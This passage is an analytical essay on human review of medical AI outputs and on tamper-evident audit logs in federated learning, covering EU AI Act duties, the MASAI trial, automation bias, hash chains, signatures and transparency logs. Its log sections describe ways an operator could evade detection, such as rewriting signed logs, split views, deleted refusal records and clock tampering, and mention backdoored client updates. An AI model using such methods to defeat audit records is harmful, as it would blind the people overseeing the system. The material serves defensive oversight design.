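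The European Commission's *Article 12* sets a matching duty to keep records. For the same biometric systems, Article 12(3) requires logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result under Article 14(5). An investigator can therefore find and question the two people. But the required minimum doesn't include how long they looked or whether one saw the other's answer. It also leaves out the input data from searches that found no match, so it is of little help in finding people the system missed.

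Under the amending regulation, published in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices. The pneumonia model would probably fall under the later date.

A system already on the market before its start date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the consortium released its model in July 2028 and then retrained it with a new hospital's data, it would need legal advice on whether the retraining counts as a significant design change.

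### How many errors review removes

Suppose Ashby now uses the finished model, and its radiologists have time to review 100 of every 1,000 outputs. The 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and the 100 that go to review contain 12 of them. The radiologists correct 70% of the errors they see, which is 8.4 on average. Another 3.6 pass through review, and the 8 errors outside the sample reach patients unchecked. The average number left is

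20 − 0.7 × 12 = 11.6

This assumes that the radiologists never change a correct output to a wrong one. If they sometimes do, the calculation becomes

errors left = E − c × r + w × (n − r)

where E is the number of errors before review, n is the number of outputs reviewed and r is the number of errors among them. The reviewers correct a share c of those errors and wrongly change a share w of the correct outputs. With w = 2%, they add about 1.8 errors to the 11.6, so 13.4 remain.

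The same radiologists would do worse if Ashby chose the outputs differently:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Corrected | Added | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 100 selected by the rule | 12 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| 100 chosen at random | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 20.6 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 25.6 |

Reviewing everything gives the worst result here because the model is right so often that even a careful reviewer has many more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one. With these values of c and w, review reduces errors only if more than about 2.8% of the reviewed outputs are wrong, and the model's overall error rate is 2%.

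The count gives all errors equal weight, but missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than sending a healthy patient for another test. Reviewing all 1,000 could still be right if it corrected mostly missed cases and added mostly false alarms. Ashby would need to estimate c and w separately for each kind of error.

Improving the selection can help as much as improving the reviewers. If the radiologists corrected every error they saw and added none, 8 errors would remain. If they still corrected 70% of the errors they saw, but the rule sent them 18 of the 20, 7.4 would remain.

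### Rules for selecting outputs

A hospital can select outputs for review by **type of harm**. Ashby might review every "no pneumonia" result for a baby or an intensive-care patient, because missing the disease in these patients is especially dangerous. Article 14(5) similarly covers every identification that someone intends to act on, however confident the system is. Staff can predict which cases they will see, and they will see those cases even if the model's confidence is wrong. But a category may contain more cases than staff can review, and the model's output will be correct in most of them.

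Selecting by **model uncertainty** concentrates review on the outputs most likely to be wrong. The model gives each X-ray a probability of pneumonia, and the software turns that into yes or no. If the probabilities are accurate, a "yes" at 55% has a 45% chance of being wrong, and a "yes" at 99% has a 1% chance. Ashby's radiologists can start with the outputs closest to 50% and continue until they run out of time.

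The rule misses errors that the model makes confidently. If the consortium had admitted Elm, the model might have learned to classify bronchitis as pneumonia with high confidence, and a person would rarely have reviewed those errors. Probabilities that are accurate at Ashby may also be wrong at Carrow, where pneumonia is ten times as common, so each hospital has to test the model's probabilities on its own patients.

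Selecting by **disagreement** requires a second opinion, which could come from another model or from the doctor who first saw the patient. Suppose two models each make 20 errors in the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and both are wrong on 8 of the same decisions. The models disagree on 24 outputs, 12 where the first is wrong and 12 where the second is. Ashby would see 12 of the first model's errors by reviewing those 24 outputs, as many as it saw by reviewing 100 in the earlier example.

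But if the models shared 18 errors, they would disagree on only four outputs, and reviewers would see only two of the first model's errors. Shared errors are a risk when the second opinion comes from a private version of the shared model, because both versions learned largely from the same data. A model from another developer might be more useful even if it were slightly less accurate.

A **random sample** finds few errors, but it helps estimate how many the other rules miss. After Ashby's rule has selected its 100 outputs, 8 errors remain among the other 900. If the radiologists also review 100 of those at random, the sample has a 39% chance of containing no errors. Since they spot only 70% of errors, the chance that they report none is 52%, so one clean sample is poor evidence that the rule is working.

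For 10,000 outputs, the same procedure would sample 1,000 of the 9,000 unselected ones. The sample would contain about nine errors, and the radiologists would find about six of them. Ashby could then estimate how many errors its rule misses, if it also knew how many its reviewers miss.

Reviewing a random sample takes time from suspicious cases. If Ashby can review only 100 outputs and picks 20 of them at random, it corrects about 1.6 fewer errors per 1,000, assuming the suspicious cases it skips are as error-prone as the others. It would lose less by skipping the least suspicious ones. But without a random sample, Ashby learns only about the outputs its rule flags, so it can't notice when the rule misses a new kind of error.

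### A trial of selective review

The Mammography Screening with AI trial (MASAI) tested such a rule in Sweden's breast-screening programme, using a commercial AI product. The trial is relevant here because it tested how to allocate human reviewers, but it didn't test federated training.

In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group of about 53,000 women, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, as reported in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*.

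The main difficulty in testing a rule like this is counting the errors that nobody noticed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The trial could therefore measure missed cases without relying on the radiologists' opinion of their own work.

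The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures and excluded 19 from the analysis. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it met that standard.

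The trial supports the claim that selective review was about as safe as double reading, but doesn't establish that it was safer. AusDoc's headline reports a 12% cut in interval cancers. The rates do differ by that much, but they correspond to only about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

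The evidence that AI support found more cancers is stronger. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI support detected 29% more cancers at screening, without more false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, was 73.8% with standard reading and significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031), according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Combining these figures gives a sensitivity of about 80% for the AI group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

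Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. By the same figures, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might have grown too slowly to cause harm. There are signs that the earlier detection was useful, though, as AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers and 27% fewer outside the luminal A subtype, which tends to be less aggressive.

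Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group needed 44% less reading work. Using one reader instead of two for every woman would have cut the work by 50%, so the rule achieved most of that reduction while keeping a second reader for the highest-risk cases.

epocrates concludes that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading. That goes slightly beyond the test, since the mammograms with the highest scores still had two readers. The trial also changed two things at once. The AI decided who got a second reader and showed the radiologists where to look, so the results can't separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the marks. A hospital that copied only the selection rule might do worse.

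The MASAI trial gives even less support to a procedure like Ashby's, in which 900 of 1,000 outputs get no human review, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

### When reviewers follow a wrong output

Reviewers who see the model's answer first may accept an error they would otherwise have noticed. Suppose a radiologist working alone would spot 90% of the model's errors, but accepts its answer without checking in 22% of cases. The correction rate falls to 0.78 × 0.90, or about 70%, the figure in Ashby's example.

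This tendency may grow as models improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accuracy creates trust and cites findings that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. It concludes that more capable systems are harder to supervise.

Harder supervision doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a better model also gives reviewers fewer errors to catch. Suppose people review every output, and an improved model makes 10 errors per 1,000 instead of 20:

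| Model | Errors before review | Share corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Improved, reviewers slightly less alert | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Improved, reviewers much less alert | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Improved, reviewers barely checking | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The improvement helps patients unless the correction rate falls below 40%. The argument in the post therefore depends on how much attention drops, and a general finding that trust reduces attention doesn't show how large the drop will be at a particular hospital. MASAI suggests that the drop needn't outweigh the benefits, since radiologists with an accurate AI missed no more cancers overall. But the trial compared complete procedures, so it doesn't show how often a radiologist gave up a correct opinion to agree with the software.

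A hospital could measure this directly by having radiologists read, say, 200 old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. They would read each one twice, several weeks apart, with and without the model's answer, in random order. For 40 of the X-rays, the answer shown would deliberately be wrong. If the radiologists read 34 of those 40 correctly on their own but only 24 after seeing the wrong answer, the wrong answers would have led to ten more errors. The hospital should also check how much the correct answers helped, because hiding the model's answer would remove that benefit too. Because the cases are old, the planted errors would not affect any patient's treatment, but radiologists who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual.

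Asking radiologists to record their own opinion before they see the model's answer should make them less likely to defer to it. They can still change their minds, but they have to notice that they are doing so. The extra step takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for the most serious cases.

### Whether review only shifts the blame

Some critics object that review can move responsibility to a person without catching many errors. If Ashby's radiologists corrected only 10% of the errors in their 100 cases, they would fix 1.2 of the 12. The other 10.8 would reach patients with a radiologist's signature. Patients would be hardly safer, but the hospital could deflect responsibility by pointing to the signature, and the university could do so by pointing to the hospital.

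Legal rules can strengthen that incentive. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a system causes harm and someone questions whether the law was obeyed, it will matter how closely a person followed the system's instructions. Clear instructions can make reviewers more careful, but their legal importance also gives the provider a reason to write instructions that nobody has time to follow.

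Those who defend review reply that a bad review procedure should be improved. IAPP reports the view that oversight works only if the person has enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to recognise when something might be wrong. The Act already requires the two people who verify a biometric identification to have competence, training and authority. The current text of Article 14 explicitly names automation bias, so the Effective Altruism Forum post's claim that the article neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the problems with human oversight is too strong. But the article requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, and a radiologist who is aware of it still needs time to look at the X-ray.

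A consortium that makes its rule for sending cases to review more cautious should also provide more reviewing time. At three minutes per case, a radiologist needs five hours to review 100 cases. If the more cautious rule sends 300 cases and the radiologist still has five hours, each case gets one minute. The longer list may contain 16 of the 20 errors instead of 12, but if the correction rate falls from 70% to 45%, the radiologist corrects 7.2 errors instead of 8.4.

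A reviewer's authority depends on working conditions as well as the job description. A radiologist has a reason to accept doubtful outputs if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a page of writing, or if a manager asks about every rejection and never about an approval. Hospitals could require the same short explanation for approvals and rejections, and check a sample of each. A rejection must also be able to change the decision, which it can't do if Ashby's booking system has already sent the patient home by the time the radiologist objects.

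Training also has to continue after the model arrives. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) propose an architecture for controlling groups of AI programs in finance. One of its six main parts is preserving people's competence to oversee those programs. They present the architecture as a research agenda and haven't shown that it works in a bank. In hospitals, too, radiologists who read far fewer X-rays may lose some of the skill that makes their review useful, and new ones may never acquire it. Regular reading without the model could preserve that skill, but it would use up some of the time the model saves.

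A hospital can find out whether its reviewers catch errors or mainly approve what they are given. The test with planted errors measures the correction rate, and random samples can be used to estimate how many errors never reach a reviewer. If the correction rate is close to zero, the hospital should change the procedure or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

Even skilled reviewers with plenty of time can miss a problem that appears only across many cases. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give an example from lending, in which a program reduces each applicant's score according to how uncertain its estimate is:

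score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets how cautious the program is. Suppose λ = 1, the pass mark is 60, and two applicants both have an estimate of 70. One has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 5, so the score is 65 and the program approves the loan. The other has a short history and an uncertainty of 15, so the score is 55 and the program refuses the loan.

A reviewer who checks that applicants with the same score get the same decision will find nothing wrong with either case, and checking more cases this way won't help. Yet if one group tends to have shorter credit histories, the program will refuse more of them even when they are just as likely to repay. Something similar could happen to Carrow's patients if the pneumonia model were less certain about them. To find such a pattern, someone has to compare results for whole groups, including the many outputs that no reviewer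 opened.

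## What a log of the process can and cannot show

People need records to look for patterns across many cases, and the consortium needs them in case somebody asks, a year after training, which hospitals took part in round 12 and why Carrow counted for less than usual. The university that ran the training also kept the log, so the hospitals may reasonably wonder whether it has changed the log since.

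A tamper-evident log lets its readers detect such changes, although it can't prevent them.

### Three entries, chained and signed

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's digest from the entry and the previous digest, so every digest depends on the whole log up to that point. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version could multiply the previous digest by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits.

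Suppose the log records Carrow's weight in three rounds, as a percentage, and the starting digest is 11.

| Round | Carrow's weight | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 7 × 11 + 10 = 87 | 87 |
| 13 | 5 | 7 × 87 + 5 = 614 | 14 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 × 14 + 0 = 98 | 98 |

Carrow's update in round 13 later turns out to contain a backdoor. An employee at the university changes the 5 to 0 to make it look as if Carrow was already in quarantine. Anyone who repeats the calculation for round 13 now gets 609, which gives a digest of 09. The log has 14, so the check fails at that round.

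If the employee also replaces the 14 with 09, round 13 passes but round 14 fails, because 7 × 9 + 0 is 63 and the log has 98. If the employee then replaces the 98 with 63, every check passes. Only someone who wrote down the 98 beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

With two-digit digests, different entries often share a digest by chance. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two that do.

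The university also adds a digital signature to each entry using its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder signed exactly that entry. The table applies to signatures that each cover one entry and not its digest.

| Change to the log | Digest check | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key changes the 5 to 0 | Fails at round 13 | Fails at round 13 |
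| The same person also recalculates the digests | Passes | Fails at round 13 |
| Someone without the key deletes round 13 | Fails at round 14 | Passes |
| Someone without the key deletes round 14 | Passes | Passes |
| The university changes the 5, recalculates and signs again | Passes | Passes |

FLA3, the platform built for the blood-count consortium, relies on signatures to protect its log. Whenever its decision point permits or refuses a request, it records the details it evaluated and the outcome in a log file. It signs the record only if someone has configured a signing key. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a hash chain, so someone with access to the files could delete the record of a refusal without invalidating the remaining signatures.

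The consortium could detect a missing record by counting. FLA3's server requests a decision on every registered hospital in every round, so three hospitals and 100 rounds should produce 300 decision records. If there are only 299, a reader can use the other entries to work out which hospital and round are missing.

Zhang and colleagues also claim non-repudiation, which means that the signer can't later deny having made a record. Here the decision point signs the record, so the signature is evidence of what the server decided, but it doesn't prove that Brook sent the request.

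### When the log's owner rewrites it

The university holds the signing key, so it can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. It can also keep two logs and show Ashby the one that ends in 98 and Carrow the one that ends in 63. This is called a split view. Both logs pass every check, so neither hospital can detect it alone.

The hospitals can detect whether the university has given them different versions of the log by comparing their latest digests. A SHA-256 digest fits in a short email and depends on every earlier entry, so three hospitals could exchange digests after every round with very little effort. They need to do this without going through the university. Each hospital also has to keep its old digests, because otherwise the university could wait months, rewrite the record of round 13 and give everyone the same false version.

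A million phones can't all compare digests with one another directly, so large systems use a public append-only log. These logs usually arrange the digests of their entries in a Merkle tree. With four entries A, B, C and D, the software combines the digests of A and B into one digest, combines those of C and D into another, and then combines these two into a single digest called the root.

API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, describes the two checks this makes possible. One of them, an inclusion proof, shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies D's digest and the combined digest of A and B. The reader calculates the remaining digests and compares the result with the published root. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 digests.

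A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without rewriting it. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the operator supplies the combined digest of the four new entries. The reader combines that digest with the old root and should get the new root.

These checks depend on everyone having the same root. An operator could show different roots to two groups of readers and give each group valid proofs, so independent parties have to compare roots, as the hospitals compare digests.

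Someone also has to read the entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker who releases a malicious version of a software package can't hide or delete its entry. The package's maintainers can watch for entries with its name and get an alert when an unexpected version appears. If nobody watches, the malicious version stays in use even though the log recorded it.

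### A public log of approved server code

Google uses a public log in a system that collects statistics from phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google first used the technique in its keyboard app, Gboard, and later in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech. Both uses are analytics, not model training, although Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that the underlying framework also applies to machine learning.

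The system is described in most detail by Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. It works as follows:

1. Google writes an access policy that names the programs allowed to process the data and certain settings, such as those that control how much random noise protects the results. The public log records the policy's digest and the software of a key service, which runs in protected hardware.
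2. Before it uploads anything, a phone checks an inclusion proof for the policy and another for the key service's software. It also checks that its encryption key comes from that service.
3. The phone encrypts its data and attaches the policy.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that the policy names.
5. Outsiders can read the source code, compile it themselves and compare the digest with the one in the log.

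The phone's check is meant to prevent a split view. If Google wanted to give one person's phone a more permissive policy, it would first have to put that policy in the public log. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes the framework behind the system, explains that outsiders can monitor the log to find every program and policy a phone could accept. In that design, the inclusion proof is a signature from the log's operator, so the phone relies on the operator to publish what it signs.

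The log shows which programs may process the data, but not which ones did. A policy can approve several versions of a program, though usually only one runs. Google's standard policy also leaves out the exact processing before the results are combined, which can include the question a language model answers about each transcript. Cheu and colleagues omit it because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on it. A consortium training a model couldn't omit the equivalent step, because how a program crops or relabels X-rays affects what the model learns.

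The system also doesn't stop fake phones from uploading data or someone from learning about the data from clues such as a program's timing. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find more such weaknesses in protected hardware. They describe a new cryptographic layer that keeps individual data hidden even if the hardware fails.

Publishing a program's digest doesn't make the program good, either. An article in ACM Queue proposes a similar public ledger for cloud services and accepts that nobody can guarantee that all malicious code will be caught beforehand. The ledger lets anyone who becomes suspicious examine exactly what ran. An entry's usefulness depends on the claim it contains. A talk at Transparency.dev's 2025 summit proposed that developers sign claims that someone could prove false. "This program comes from this source code"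 meets that standard, unlike "this program is trustworthy".

### From the log to the model

Suppose the university presents its log as evidence that the pneumonia model is sound, meaning that it works well for the intended patients and has no hidden faults. Its argument needs four premises:

1. The log records every relevant event, and records it correctly.
2. Nobody has altered the records.
3. The recorded actions follow the policy.
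4. Following the policy produces a sound model.

If all four are true, the model is sound. Hash chains, signatures and outside copies mainly support the claim that nobody has altered the records. A copy protects only the entries it contains, so if the hospitals receive copies once a day, the university can rewrite any entry made since the last copy until the next one is sent.

### Missing and false entries

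PoCoFL's proofs cover only the updates that the coordinator recorded. Suppose the university drops Carrow's update in round 12 before recording it, and averages the other two. The new value is 0.53 instead of 0.58, and the university can still prove that it combined the recorded updates correctly.

George and colleagues suggest a public append-only log to close this gap. Carrow would post a digest of its update there before the deadline, and the university would have to explain why the update wasn't in the average. But the digest shows only that Carrow had an update, not that Carrow sent it. The university could say that nothing arrived, and Carrow might in fact have withheld the update to make the university look dishonest. The agreement could avoid this dispute by having hospitals post the encrypted update itself and counting that as delivery.

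A log kept at the server cannot record some events. If someone at Carrow relabels X-rays before training, for example, the university cannot log the change.

An entry can also be false when it is written. Brook's ethics approval expires at noon. If someone set the university's clock back by an hour, FLA3 would treat a 12:30 request as an 11:30 request, permit it and sign a record with the wrong time. Nobody would have altered the log, and the recorded decision would follow the policy.

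Google's key service partly defends against this by keeping a record of the latest time it has received, which can only move forward. If Google set the clock far back, phones would reject new encryption keys as already expired. If Google set it far forward, the service would erase the keys to data it already held. Cheu and colleagues conclude that Google has a reason to keep the clock accurate, though outsiders can't verify that it does.

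Clients can supply false entries too. In *Smart Policy Control for Securing Federated Learning Management System* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and Atiquzzaman, 2023), each client records its model's digest and accuracy, and the number of passes it made through its data. The coordinating system has the model, so it can recalculate the digest. It also compares the reported number of passes with the number it recommended, but a client that skipped training could simply report the recommended number, and a blockchain would store that false entry unchanged.

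### GAFL's trust scores

GAFL logs each client's scores, change in trust, decision and final weight, and links the records with SHA-256. Janardhan and colleagues checked 140 hash chains, and all passed. That number matches one chain for each combination of seven scenarios, four methods and five random seeds.

One of the results nevertheless conflicts with the paper's own rules. In one scenario, two clients used the wrong policy version in every round. GAFL quarantined them all 250 times, and their mean trust at the end was 0.4790. But a failed mandatory check sets the conduct score Q to zero, so trust keeps only 70% of its value each round and should have fallen from 0.5 to

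0.5 × 0.7²⁵ ≈ 0.00007

A possible explanation is that the software set only the compliance score to zero and still gave these clients credit for fairness, stable explanations and ordinary-looking updates. With a fairness score of 0.825, an explanation score of almost 1 and an anomaly score of 0.5, Q would be

0.25 × 0.825 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

and trust would settle at about the same value. This is close to the reported figure, but the cause is an inference. The text might describe a different version of the rule from the one in the software, or the table of results might contain a mistake.

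The discrepancy didn't affect the model in these tests, because quarantined clients have no weight regardless of their trust. It would matter once a client returned from quarantine. After one good round with Q = 0.85, the client's trust would be 0.59 if it had started from 0.479, and 0.26 if it had started from almost zero. Its raw score under GAFL's formula would then be about twice what it should be under the written rule.

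A hash chain can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it protects whatever number the software calculated. An auditor could find the mistake by recalculating one record. After a single failed check, trust should fall from 0.50 to 0.35, but under the suspected error it would fall only to 0.49. GAFL's records include the data needed for this recalculation, but the auditor would also have to compare them with the written policy.

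### Following a poor policy

The hospitals could follow every rule and still produce a bad model. Suppose all three use the same brand of X-ray machine, and the policy has no rule about machines. The model might then fail at a hospital with another brand, even if the log is complete, correct and unaltered. George and colleagues also point out that a proof of compliance doesn't by itself make a system lawful to use.

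A breach of the rules doesn't show that the model is bad, either. If Brook trained for half an hour after its approval expired, the study might be invalid, but the extra training on genuine X-rays could have improved the model. A log is therefore better evidence of whether the consortium acted properly than of how well the model works. To find out how well it works, the consortium has to test it on patients, including patients from hospitals outside the federation.

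### What a log helps with

Even if a log can't establish that the model is sound, it can make an investigation much shorter. Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *RollupFL*, describe an audit system that calculates one digest for each round:

Hₜ = H(Hₜ₋₁, h(Aₜ), h(θₜ₊₁))

Aₜ is the set of records for all the updates in round t, θₜ₊₁ is the model that the round produced, and h and H are hash functions. The formula ties each model version to the updates the server received and to every earlier round. If the university has to restore the model from before an infection, it can check that its saved copy is the right one.

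A log also helps with attribution. If Carrow signs its updates, it can't easily deny having sent one, and the university can't invent an update and blame Carrow. This depends on Carrow keeping its key secure, since anyone who stole the key could sign in Carrow's name.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared an ordinary log with a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that also stored clients' signatures. When 30% of clients were malicious, the auditor identified 65% of the attackers with the ordinary log and 95% with the blockchain. The signatures don't obviously explain the increase, because a signature proves who sent an update but not whether the update was harmful.

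They also report "tamper detection" of 58% for the ordinary log and 92% for the blockchain. They define this as the share of malicious updates the auditor detected, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor noticed a change to the log. If the original digests are intact, a SHA-256 check should catch practically every altered record.

The audit took place after training, so it didn't stop any attacks. A log might deter some attackers by making them easier to catch, but this experiment couldn't test that, because its simulated attackers followed their program whether or not anyone kept a log.

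Repeatable checks, like those on PoCoFL's public records, are a less speculative benefit of a log. But they work only for rules that a program can evaluate, not for judgements like a data manager's conclusion that Carrow's explanation was convincing.

### What it costs

The delay is usually small. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the time per round, in milliseconds, for three ways of combining updates:

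| Audit | Averaging | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.42 | 44.44 | 46.98 |
| Ordinary log | 49.99 | 50.08 | 50.51 |
| Blockchain | 136.68 | 134.43 | 135.11 |

With averaging, the ordinary log added about 6 milliseconds and the blockchain about 92. If a round takes an hour, neither delay matters. But the test used a small model for handwritten digits, with 20 of 50 clients taking part in each round. The times supposedly include training and communication, but 44 milliseconds is very fast for both, so a real network could give quite different results. Janardhan and colleagues didn't measure how long GAFL took to write its log.

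The storage a log needs depends on whether the consortium keeps the full updates or only their digests. Three hospitals produce 300 updates in 100 rounds. The SHA-256 digests of those updates take up less than 10 kilobytes, while the full updates could take up gigabytes. But a digest is only useful if somebody still has the update to check against it. If the university keeps the digests and Carrow keeps the updates, a dishonest Carrow can claim to have lost an update that an investigation needs.

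Stored updates are also a privacy risk. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) states that Google's training service combines updates immediately and doesn't log individual ones. Investigators have no individual updates to examine after a bad round, as with the original phone design.

Zhang and colleagues note that the GDPR requires organisations to keep records of processing but also limits how long they can store personal data. An append-only log makes deletion difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The consortium can instead keep sensitive details in separate encrypted files and put only their digests in the log. When the retention period ends, it destroys the encryption keys, which makes the files unreadable. Google's key service similarly erases keys on a schedule, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify that the data expire on time.

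A public log can also reveal sensitive information about the hospitals. An entry that reads "Carrow: refused, ethics approval expired" could damage Carrow's reputation even if the hospital had only filed a form late. Publishing only a digest of the entry combined with a secret random number, as in a commitment, hides the wording. The timing of entries may still reveal when a hospital joined or stopped taking part.

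People may also write less honestly if they expect a court to read the log. Suppose the data manager who clears Carrow checked 50 X-rays, found 12 doubtful labels and ran out of time. Recording this would help the next reviewer, but it would also help a patient who sued. Writing "Labels checked" is safer for the manager but almost useless to everyone else. The consortium could require numbers instead of verdicts, such as how many X-rays the manager examined and how many labels looked wrong. This would make it harder for the manager to be vague, though it wouldn't prevent lying.

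Recording a number can also make it a target. If managers are judged on the review times in the log, they can meet a five-day limit by checking 10 X-rays instead of 100. The log would then show reviews finishing on time even though they had become less thorough. Managers would probably first cut work that the log doesn't record, such as a phone call to ask how Carrow's staff label X-rays.

### The general duty in the EU AI Act

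Article 12(1) of the AI Act requires all high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, as George and colleagues summarise it. The Act also sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems. George and colleagues add that the Act leaves the technical means open, so hash chains and public logs can make the required records more credible but are not mandatory.

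George and colleagues match this duty to evidence about training, such as proofs that updates and averages followed the policy, but they stress that their comparison isn't a legal assessment. A training log alone probably wouldn't be enough, because Brook uses the pneumonia model on patients after training, and the university's log contains nothing about those X-rays. If Brook's emergency department later wants to know why the model missed a case, it needs a record of which version ran and what it produced, as well as the training log for that version.

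### Who reads the log, and when

GovTech Singapore recommends that operators have dashboards and alarms in place before a federation uses real data. The dashboards should show missing logs, delays in delivering logs to a central store, and integrity check results. If delivery takes longer than an agreed limit, an alarm should prompt someone to check the logging system. GovTech also recommends backing up the audit logs, participant lists and settings for each run.

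Software can handle these checks, but it can't do all the reading. The pneumonia consortium could divide the work like this:

| Reader | When | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Continuously | Late or missing entries and failed digest checks |
| Each hospital | After every round | Its own entries, and whether its latest digest matches the others' |
| An auditor from outside the university | During training and before release | A sample of decisions, recalculated from the written policy |
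| An investigator | After an incident | The affected updates and model versions |

An auditor who reads the log only after training, as in Chowdhury and colleagues' system, can assign responsibility but can't prevent harm during training. A mistake like the one suspected in GAFL would be present from the first failed check, so an auditor who recalculated a few entries in the first week could get it fixed before a client returned with too much trust.

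The alarm for late delivery also needs to reach someone outside the university. If copies of the log leave the university every hour, an intruder there normally has at most an hour to rewrite an entry before someone else holds the original. That could grow to a whole weekend if delivery stops on a Friday evening and the alarm goes only to the university.
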